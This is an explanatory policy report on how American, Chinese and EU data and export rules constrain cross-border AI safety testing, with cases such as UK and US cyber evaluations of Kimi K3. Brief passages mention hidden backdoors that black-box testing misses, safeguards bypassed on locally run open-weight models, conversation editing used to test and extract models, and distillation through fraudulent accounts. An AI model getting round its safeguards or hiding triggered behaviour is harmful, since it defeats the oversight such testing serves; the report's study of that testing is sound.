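# Data access rules and global AI safety under geopolitical rivalry

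## What data access rules are and what data AI safety uses

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and people in nearly every country use them. After a seven-month investigation, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses already rely widely on Chinese open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. A government whose businesses rely on foreign models wants to know whether they are safe, for instance whether they help people break into computer networks or behave differently from what their makers promised. The foreign developers hold most of the information the government needs to check this, and they are subject to another country's laws.

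The British and American governments ran into this problem in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A week after its release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In an attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. But the testers had unequal access to the models. They ran the American models with safeguards switched off, which outsiders cannot normally do without the developer's help. They ran only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it has a wide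 margin of error.

Such results also go out of date quickly. In December the British institute tested a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on new simulated networks. It found that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from the American company Anthropic, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two of ten, but ten attempts each are too few to rank them.

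Rivalry also affects testing. When NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, released an evaluation of the Chinese DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His remark gives officials in Beijing some reason to discount the evaluation, whatever its technical quality. China also runs its own tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments.

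### What counts as a data access rule

A data access rule is a law or agreement that sets who may see, test or receive data or a model, for what purpose and on what terms. Some rules restrict access, such as limits on exports and data transfers, and others expand it. For example, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, and the code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have often had less time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

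The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, puts models under rules about data in *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data*, reasoning that training encodes information from the data into the model. South Korea's privacy regulator has acted on a similar idea. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows*, it ordered the Chinese payments company Alipay to destroy AI models containing personal information that had gone to China in breach of Korean law.

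The OECD's guiding principle is that data and models should be as open as possible and as closed as necessary to protect interests such as national security, privacy and intellectual property. This is a workable starting point between allies, but it resolves few disagreements between rivals because each state judges for itself what is necessary.

### Five kinds of information

Safety testers draw on five kinds of information, and each has some value to a competitor or a hostile state.

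| Information | What a safety tester learns | What a rival could gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Which dangerous subjects the model may have learned | Costly methods of choosing and cleaning data |
| Model weights and internals | Abilities and behaviours that ordinary questions do not bring out | The model itself, or clues to its design |
| Evaluation questions and results | What the model can do, and how far to trust the developer's own verdict | Test answers to train on, and a list of weak safeguards |
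| Incident and misuse reports | What has gone wrong in real use | Attacks that work |
| User logs | How people actually use the model | Personal and commercial secrets, and model answers to train on |

Testers often do not need access to the training data itself. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. At the first, a company lists the topics it excluded and the dual-use subjects it kept, meaning those with both harmless and harmful applications. At the second, it gives the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. Only at the third can evaluators query the dataset and study how the company assembled it, which is also the level at which a competitor could copy the method. The proportions alone can provide much of the answer to whether a model was trained on a lot of material about pathogens, provided the company reports them truthfully.

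Testers can have different levels of access to a model's weights and internals. With black-box access, a tester can only send questions and read answers. This is comparatively safe for the developer, but no sample of questions covers everything a user might type, and such testing has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour. White-box access uncovers more because the tester can inspect the model's internal signals and retrain it. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include, for example, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities make measurements more precise, but they also let an outsider infer the model's size and architecture.

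Evaluation questions lose their value once a developer trains on them, because the score rises and nobody can tell whether the model has changed in any way that matters. Results can reveal more than questions do, because a transcript may name specific pathogens or show which safeguard failed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds a less obvious risk, that of revealing elicitation techniques, which testers use to draw out a model's best performance. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers now write it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A rival who learned an unpublished technique of similar value would get a better model with little effort.

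Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues note, so they miss what companies don't disclose. A detailed incident report explains how the failure happened, which can help attackers as well as defenders. An agreed definition of an incident and a common reporting form don't carry this risk.

User logs are the most personal of the five. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that for the highest levels of assurance, auditors should sample logs at random to detect whether a company has withheld something. Logs also contain the model's answers, which a rival can use for distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). But a rival can also collect answers by asking the model questions. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers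 did this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Withholding logs from foreign testers therefore probably protects the users more than it protects the model.

### Copying, inspecting and verifying

Access to safety data comes in three levels, which resemble the options of a landlord checking whether a tenant can pay the rent. The landlord might keep copies of her bank statements, read them without keeping copies, or ask the bank to confirm that she earns more than a certain amount.

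Testers have the most freedom when they receive a copy, which the owner cannot take back. CAISI had a copy of GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. Its assessment, completed on 8 July, covered general ability, hacking, sensitive biology questions and resistance to hijacking. That was a much wider range than the British and American testers managed with Kimi K3 later that month. CAISI (2026) also pointed out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

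A copy of the weights is only one of the five kinds of information, and it does not include the training data, the developer's incident reports or the logs. The House Committee on Homeland Security warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Foreign governments also may not get copies of future models, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced ones.

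On-site inspection lets testers examine material without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which "clean teams" examine a firm's secrets inside isolated "clean rooms" and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. It is easier to control which documents leave the room than what inspectors remember. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see what security systems it has. A government may mind this much more when the inspector comes from a rival state.

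Verifying a claim discloses the least information. Bucknall and colleagues borrow an example to distinguish verification from assessment. Finding out what data went into a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting a claim that the developer trained a given model on a given dataset is verification. The answer can be a simple yes or no, and some technical methods aim to prove it without exposing the data.

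Verification is different from a company's written assurance. OpenAI once attested to METR, an independent evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was useful context, but it rested on OpenAI's word. Even a verified claim covers only the question somebody thought to ask, while a tester with a copy can discover a danger by accident that nobody had listed.

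### How different rulebooks can coexist

Governments with different rules on access and testing can remove the differences or manage them. Removing them means adopting identical rules, which trade specialists call harmonisation. EU countries come close to this for medicines. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* describes how they share a single regulatory system and automatically recognise the results of each other's inspections of medicine makers.

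Interoperable rules stay separate but work together. People drive on opposite sides of the road in Britain and France, but the road signs are similar enough that a driver from one country can drive in the other. In AI, two regulators with different laws might accept the same incident form or the same set of test documents. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and distinguishes it from technical interoperability, which is the connection of the systems themselves. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit group, instead distinguishes between aligned policies and aligned institutions. *Interoperability in AI Governance*, from Tech Policy Press, found no global agreement on the term.

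Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's test results. For example, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a telephone against the importing country's rules, and the telephone goes on sale there without a second test. The importing country keeps all its safety requirements. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a transatlantic consumer group, notes that mutual recognition may rest on harmonised rules but does not have to.

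Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements worldwide. They found only two arrangements, the EU's and the one between Australia and New Zealand, in which countries go further and accept each other's rules. Of six sector agreements that the United States and the EU made in 1998, only two were in operation when they wrote, even though the governments were friendly and the agreements covered products such as electrical goods and pleasure boats.

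A more encouraging and probably closer precedent is the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data for chemical safety tests, which by the OECD's estimate saves more than €309 million a year. It combines acceptance of foreign results with harmonised testing tools. An AI version would likewise need governments to agree first on what a proper test is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, already gives countries credit if their national accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement. But those arrangements cover certifiers and laboratories in general, so a signature is weak evidence that anyone would accept a foreign test of an AI model.

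### Who would cooperate, and how

Governments can also pursue the same safety goal while exchanging very little. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, in which the parties agree on goals and then work towards them independently and in parallel. They define collaboration as joint work on a shared goal, and use cooperation to cover both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without any joint effort to carry it out. The test of Kimi K3 was collaboration, though between two allies and on a third country's model. Access rules constrain collaboration more than coordination, because joint work usually requires at least one party to hand something over or give others access to it.

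A bloc here is a state or group of states with its own rules on data and AI. The three that matter most are the United States and its allies, China and its partners, and the European Union. These groupings are loose and overlap. Most EU members are American allies in defence, but the EU has its own rules. EU decisions allow personal data to flow to Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that all four have also joined a group building a more flexible alternative, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules. China belongs to BRICS, whose members have nearly half the world's population, but membership does not bind India or Brazil to Chinese data rules.

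Many countries belong to none of the three blocs. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, calls for African countries to manage their own data and AI. The debate over data access matters particularly to countries that import most of their models, because they depend on safety data that others hold.

Proposals for dealing with the divide take three broad approaches. Some people want common access rules, open to every country, because the risks cross borders regardless of politics. Others think safety data reveals too much to a rival and would share it only among allies. Still others would have each bloc do its own safety work and keep a narrow channel between the blocs for urgent warnings and a few claims that each side can verify.

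## How the United States, China and the European Union restrict data and models

Any approach governments choose has to start from existing laws on what can cross their borders, few of which mention AI safety. The United States mostly restricts who may receive Americans' personal data and advanced chips. For about two weeks in June 2026, it also restricted who could receive two particular models. China restricts exports of data that it considers important to the state, and since October 2026 it has also required companies to register exports of some AI technologies. The European Union protects personal data even after it leaves the EU but puts hardly any limits of its own on exporting models.

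The United States, China and the European Union all treat letting a foreigner look at data as handing it over. The American rule on personal data defines access to include reading and viewing. Chinese regulators treat a remote query from abroad as an export. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. So a tester who reads user logs over a remote connection and keeps no copy faces the same legal hurdles as one who downloads them.

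### American limits on personal data

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, CU Anschutz's guide for researchers at its Colorado medical campus, lists the rule's six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The department justified the rule by saying that these governments could exploit Americans' data to harm national security.

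The Department of Justice rule *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* applies to dealings with "covered persons". These include companies with their main office in one of the six countries, companies at least half-owned from those countries, foreign employees of either kind of company, and people who live mainly in those countries. Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person, so a Chinese citizen who works at a laboratory in California may read logs that her former colleague in Shanghai may not.

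The rule applies only to data on more than a set number of people: 100 for genomic data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and 10,000 for health or financial data. The limit is 1,000 devices for precise location data and 100,000 people for linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number. If a dataset mixes these categories, the lowest of their limits applies. Everything that one party gives another over 12 months counts towards the total, so sending the data in batches doesn't avoid the rule. Removing names or encrypting the data doesn't avoid it either, presumably because a state that holds other datasets might work out who the people are.

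The rule also treats different kinds of agreement differently. It prohibits selling or licensing the data to a covered person, or making a "similar commercial" deal. It permits vendor, employment and investment agreements if the American side meets federal security requirements designed to keep the covered person away from the data. Other dealings fall outside the rule. One example in the rule is an American institution that runs medical research in its own laboratory in a country of concern, without any of these agreements.

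The rule also affects some exchanges between allies. The legal blog Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) explains that an American company selling covered data to any other foreign buyer must include a contract term that bars the buyer from passing it on to a country of concern. A British institute that licensed American user logs would have to accept that term.

The rule has several exemptions, but none is for AI safety. Privacy World mentions those for official business of the US government, financial services and transactions within a corporate group. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) also lists exemptions for telecommunications, clinical studies and the approval of medicines. The department considered exempting research without federal funding, but did not do so in the final rule. Because the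 exemption for official business covers federal grantees and contractors, a laboratory working for CAISI could lawfully make an exchange that a privately funded laboratory could not.

Another exemption covers transfers that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises. The department already applies it to an international framework for sharing influenza data. Transfers under an AI safety agreement between Washington and Beijing could probably qualify too, without any change to the rule.

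Congress also passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, which applies no matter how few people the data covers. It prohibits data brokers from giving sensitive data, including private messages, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. The law defines a broker as a company that trades in data it did not collect from the people concerned. Even a testing laboratory might fit this definition if it received chats from a developer and exchanged them for something of value.

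### American limits on chips, models and outputs

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip policy towards China in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review instead.

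Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent them over the internet from data centres outside China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, tightened the rules on such rentals. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

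Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A safety test of a finished model might well need fewer. But the threshold seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, including those in linked data centres, so a small test could still push an operator over it. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, but mentions no similar exemption for safety testing.

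The bureau justifies the rule by saying that rented computing can be used to train models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule will probably slow Chinese developers down. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to be 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

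The United States regulates model weights less than chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of certain advanced models, as part of a wider rule that the government never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally removed the category. Americans who export weights still face general controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses, but no export category now covers weights specifically.

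Commerce can still restrict individual models. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over security concerns. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the block was first eased about a fortnight later, when Anthropic was allowed to supply some "trusted" American firms. The block had evidently applied to American customers too. Commerce ended the remaining limits on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). A foreign institute therefore can't be sure of keeping access to an American model throughout a long evaluation.

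Companies add restrictions of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Their main worry is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this with American models.

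Zhou (2026) finds in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US federal government had no comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October and had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over the practice. Zhou also reports that Anthropic took its own measure against distillation. It stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, because people had used such edits to extract the model's reasoning. Safety testers also edit conversations, for example to see whether a model that appears to have agreed to a harmful request will carry on. Testers without a special arrangement with Anthropic have presumably lost that method.

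### Chinese limits on data

China's Data Security Law of 2021 sorts data by how much harm its loss could do to the state and the public. The category that matters most to companies is "important data", whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before sending such data abroad. The definition is broad, but since March 2024 the regulator has let companies treat data as ordinary unless an authority has told them, or announced publicly, that it is important.

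The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, sets rules for data about people. Since the 2024 changes, the procedure depends on how many people's data a company exports in a calendar year:

| Personal data exported in a year | What the company must do |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | No export procedure |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
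| Fewer than 10,000 people, sensitive data | Standard contract or certification |
| At least 10,000 people with sensitive data, or more than 1 million people in all | Security assessment by the regulator |

Sensitive data includes data on health, finances, religious belief and location tracking, and any data about children under 14. Even where no export procedure applies, the company generally needs each person's separate consent. Properly anonymised data falls outside the law, whereas the American rules cover it. The 2024 changes also exempted data produced in academic cooperation from export procedures if it contains no personal or important data, which is the closest Chinese data law comes to a research exemption.

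Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval, even voluntarily. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law does the same for personal information. In serious cases, the fine under the Data Security Law can reach 5 million yuan. That law's stated purpose is to protect sovereignty, security and development interests, but the two articles also give Beijing a way to resist American courts that demand documents directly from Chinese companies.

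A private tester in California is clearly not a law-enforcement body. CAISI's status is less clear because it belongs to the same department as the office that enforces export controls. A cautious Chinese company would probably ask for approval before sending CAISI an incident report.

Chinese regulations from 2021 forbid people from giving unpublished details of a flaw in a network product to foreigners other than the product's maker. A report on how an AI model broke into a system could easily contain such details.

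### China's new limits on AI technology

Until October 2026 it was unclear whether China would restrict its models as well as its data. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly out of concern about American models such as Mythos. In a speech later that month, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, read the speech as a sign that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

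In October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48) to add 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, and took comments until 15 November. The proposal leans towards openness for ordinary models and control for dangerous or strategic ones. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls.

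The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, destination, use and expected price. The requirement is not a ban, and *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that AI companies can carry on selling as usual.

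China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed revising its list of technologies that are prohibited or restricted from export. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry says that it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that the controls target no particular country. The revised list would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports a further prohibition on the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. According to *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026), the draft concentrates on the strongest models.

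These are largely the abilities that foreign testers most want to examine, and the draft would still allow them some access. The ministry says that questioning a restricted model over the internet, or using it through an app or website, does not count as exporting it, but installing it on servers abroad does. Companies would get near-automatic licences to open-source their technology or do joint research with foreign resources. However, the ministry describes these licences as a convenience for restricted technologies, so they may not help with prohibited ones. It also promises easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, which suggests that Beijing too is making access depend partly on partnership.

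### European limits on data

The EU, by contrast, justifies its main restriction on privacy grounds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats privacy as a fundamental right that people should not lose because a company moves their data abroad. Data may flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate. American companies qualify if they join the Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 arrangement under which they promise to follow certain privacy rules. The Commission has made no adequacy decision for China.

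Without an EU decision that a country protects personal data adequately, a company usually relies on standard contract clauses and must check that the destination country's laws will not undermine them. This is difficult for China because a contract cannot stop the Chinese state from demanding data. The GDPR makes it easier to reuse personal data for scientific research but still limits transfers. A separate exception allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but only if EU or national law recognises the interest, and no EU law recognises testing foreign AI models in general as such an interest.

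The Data Act has governed non-personal data since September 2025. Article 32 requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where that would break EU or national law. A foreign court order or official demand can be recognised if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, the provider may hand over data only if the foreign legal system requires the authorities to give reasons, keeps the demand specific and proportionate, and lets a court hear the provider's objections, and even then it may hand over only the minimum.

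Article 32 resembles China's Article 36 but is much narrower. It binds cloud providers, while the Chinese article binds everyone in the country. It also concerns demands from governments, so a European developer can still choose to show its test results to a foreign institute. The EU says it aims to protect trade secrets and sensitive public data and to increase businesses' trust in the cloud.

The European Commission's Data Union Strategy, published in November 2025, aims to give European AI developers more data while keeping sensitive non-personal data out of countries with weak protection. The Commission also promised guidelines on how foreign countries treat European data and tools to prevent leakage. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it proposed on the same day, would merge several data laws into the Data Act and let companies refuse to share trade secrets that might end up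 in countries with weaker protection.

The Omnibus proposal that could matter most to testers would narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a recipient who had no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. A laboratory could then receive coded user logs with far fewer formalities. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this change in February 2026 because they thought it would weaken privacy. The example below applies the GDPR and the Data Act without the Omnibus amendments.

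The EU's list of sensitive exports does not specifically include model weights. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract personal data from the weights, sending them to Shanghai might count as sending the data.

### One exchange under three sets of rules

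Suppose a developer in Shanghai and an independent laboratory in California want to compare how safeguards fail by exchanging benchmark questions, 20,000 user chats that show misuse, and model weights. An American developer supplied the laboratory's chats and weights and has agreed to the exchange. EU law matters only if some of the material comes from Europe or concerns people there.

| Item and direction | American law | Chinese law | EU law, where it applies |
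| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, California to Shanghai | Allowed, unless they contain export-controlled knowledge | Allowed | Allowed |
| Questions, Shanghai to California | Allowed | Allowed, but unclear for hacking methods | Allowed |
| Chats, California to Shanghai | Barred above the limits if the swap is commercial; unclear below them | Allowed | Contract clauses and a check of Chinese law, which may fail |
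| Chats, Shanghai to California | Allowed | Depends on the number of people and the sensitivity of the data | Allowed if the laboratory has joined the Data Privacy Framework, or under contract clauses |
| Weights, California to Shanghai | Allowed if already public; otherwise usually allowed, but Commerce can block a model | Allowed | Unclear if the weights contain personal data |
| Weights, Shanghai to California | Allowed | Allowed if already public; otherwise registration now, and a licence or a ban under the draft | Unclear if the weights contain personal data |

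**Benchmark questions** are the easiest to exchange because they normally contain nothing about real people. American export law also exempts published information and basic research that the researchers intend to publish. But testers keep their best questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and secret questions lose this exemption. Most still need no licence, but detailed questions about weapons or dangerous pathogens might, because the reference answers may contain knowledge that the United States controls. China's exemption for academic cooperation would cover most questions sent abroad, though perhaps not those from a private laboratory. A set of hacking tasks with worked solutions might come close to the technologies on the October list.

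**User chats** cause the most trouble. The American limit of 10,000 for health or financial data applies to the number of Americans in the logs, not the number of chats. If 4,000 people wrote the 20,000 chats, the logs can't reach the limit. If 20,000 people wrote them and most mentioned an illness or a bank account, the logs would exceed it. If the logs include precise location, the limit is 1,000 devices. The laboratory could argue that a free exchange for safety research is not a commercial deal, but this might not hold because each side gives the other something of value. Even below the limits, the 2024 Act on data brokers might apply. A federal grant for the work could exempt the exchange from the Justice Department's rule as official business.

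Chats from Shanghai can enter the United States freely. In one of the Justice Department's examples, the rule does not apply when a covered person gives an American access to data that the covered person already holds. China, however, restricts the export of the chats. The developer needs a security assessment if at least 10,000 of the Chinese users revealed sensitive information, and a standard contract or certification if fewer did. If none did, it needs no export procedure, as long as its other exports that year don't take the total past 100,000 people. It may also have to delete details of unpublished software flaws from the chats, though these could be the most useful part for studying misuse.

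A table showing how often each type of misuse occurred would avoid nearly all of this, but the laboratory would then have to trust the developer's counts.

**Model weights** are easy to exchange once a developer has published them, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. To share unpublished weights, the Shanghai developer would have to register if its model used a listed technology, and under the draft it would later need a licence. Beijing might grant one almost automatically if it accepted the testing as joint research, but the ministry has not said whether evaluation counts. The United States has no standing rule that requires a licence for weights in general, although Commerce showed in June that it can intervene. A leading developer would be very unlikely to agree to exchange unpublished weights, since they are its most valuable secret.

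If a model's weights stay in their home country, testers abroad can still query the model over the internet. China's draft would still let the laboratory in California do this, even with restricted models. The developer in Shanghai could not test the leading closed American models this way, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve customers in China.

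## The case for common access rules open to every country

The testers in Shanghai and California would have to satisfy two or three legal systems just to exchange one set of chats. Supporters of common access rules want the governments of all countries to draft the terms of such exchanges together. They argue that countries should share the information needed to manage the risks, because the risks cross borders. A ministry in Nairobi that relies on a foreign model has as much reason as a ministry in Washington to want the model's test results, but far less power to get them.

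Sharing among allies would do little for that ministry. *The Future of Data Governance for Development* (Bovarini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a student report for a UN working group, makes a similar point about data in general. Several trade agreements set rules for data that crosses borders, but only for their members, and many countries belong to none of them. The students conclude that international action is perhaps the only viable route to coherent and enforceable global standards, though they expect some fragmentation to persist.

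Most people who argue for common rules are thinking about economic development, privacy or trade, and AI safety is a small part of their case. As a result, their proposals deal more with training data and personal data than with model weights or test results.

### The UN working group

The UN is the main place where governments are trying to agree on common rules for data. In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political commitment with five objectives. The fourth covers data and the fifth covers AI. ITU's *Interoperable data governance* reproduces the Compact's paragraph 48, in which governments promised to support interoperability between national, regional and international data rules. They also asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a working group, and encouraged the group to report by the General Assembly's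 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The paragraph concerns data "as relevant for development" and does not mention AI.

The group has 54 members, 27 of them states and 27 from business, civil society, universities and technical bodies. According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the states include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan and Germany. Britain and France are not members, though any UN member may send observers.

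At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States argued that states should govern data at the national level, according to UN CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025). It wanted the group to help members share information, build capacity and understand each other's rules, and it opposed writing universal principles. It refused to reaffirm the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, while Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the compact's language on them. It also insisted that members adopt every published text by consensus, even a summary of their disagreements.

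The last demand would have let any member suppress the record of a dispute, and the group did not accept it. Instead, in July 2025 members adopted a method they call "modified consensus". They first try to agree on a position. If they cannot, they try to agree on a description of their differences. If that fails too, the chair writes a balanced note that does not present any side as the majority or minority. Nick Ashton-Hart, a member from the consultancy APCO, explained in Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025) that the method is meant to show differences of view in context and stop anyone from using them to veto the whole document. The Americans did better on the development goals. The terms of reference cite paragraph 48 instead of repeating or dropping the contested language.

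Agreeing on these terms took two full meetings. Members then divided the work into four tracks, each led by one government and one non-state member. By September 2025 the secretariat had summarised between 23 and 31 submissions for each track.

| Track | Main points in the submissions | Possible use for AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles | A baseline centred on people's rights, which each sector applies flexibly | Shared terms for using personal data in tests |
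| Interoperability | Linking national rules could help trade and public services, but it could also lower privacy standards and strengthen dominant companies | Common incident forms and test documents |
| Sharing benefits | Benefits include social, cultural and environmental gains as well as money | Test results in return for data |
| Data flows | Intermediaries, standards and privacy technologies can make sharing safer, but developing countries often lack capacity | Ways to test on user logs without handing over a full copy |

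The group was still working on its report in November 2026. UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* announced a June discussion of an early version, the "zero draft". UNCTAD then called a seventh meeting for 8–9 September and an eighth for 4–5 November, whose stated purpose was still to prepare the report. The group may still meet its deadline, because the 81st session runs until September 2027. Renata Ávila, who co-leads the interoperability track, thought UN limits would keep the report under 30 pages, which leaves little room for detailed rules.

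The zero draft, as quoted by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, says that "AI systems depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". The partnership wants the group to go further and treat data used to train a model differently from data the model only processes to answer a question. A company can delete a prompt, but removing information from a trained model is very difficult.

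This distinction could help safety testers. A common rule might let a foreign laboratory run user logs through a test and then delete them, but forbid it to train on them. That would address one of the main worries about showing logs to a rival, if somebody could check that the laboratory complied.

Two other UN bodies deal with AI directly, and both build on the compact. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data describes as a forum where states and other interested parties discuss problems and solutions. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The *Submission to the CSTD 30 Request for inputs* (2026) from ODET, the UN's office for digital technologies, already draws on the panel's preliminary report. Such a panel could give all governments, including those that cannot afford to test models themselves,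 the same account of the evidence, but it can only assess what developers and testers disclose.

### China's proposals

China also calls for wider cooperation. On 18 November 2026, President Xi Jinping urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). He was speaking to business leaders, and in the passage Stan quotes he celebrated new companies and large models rather than safety. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose members would get easier terms under the country's draft export controls.

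Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, thinks that Washington wants global AI rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage, and that China only wants a fairer say.

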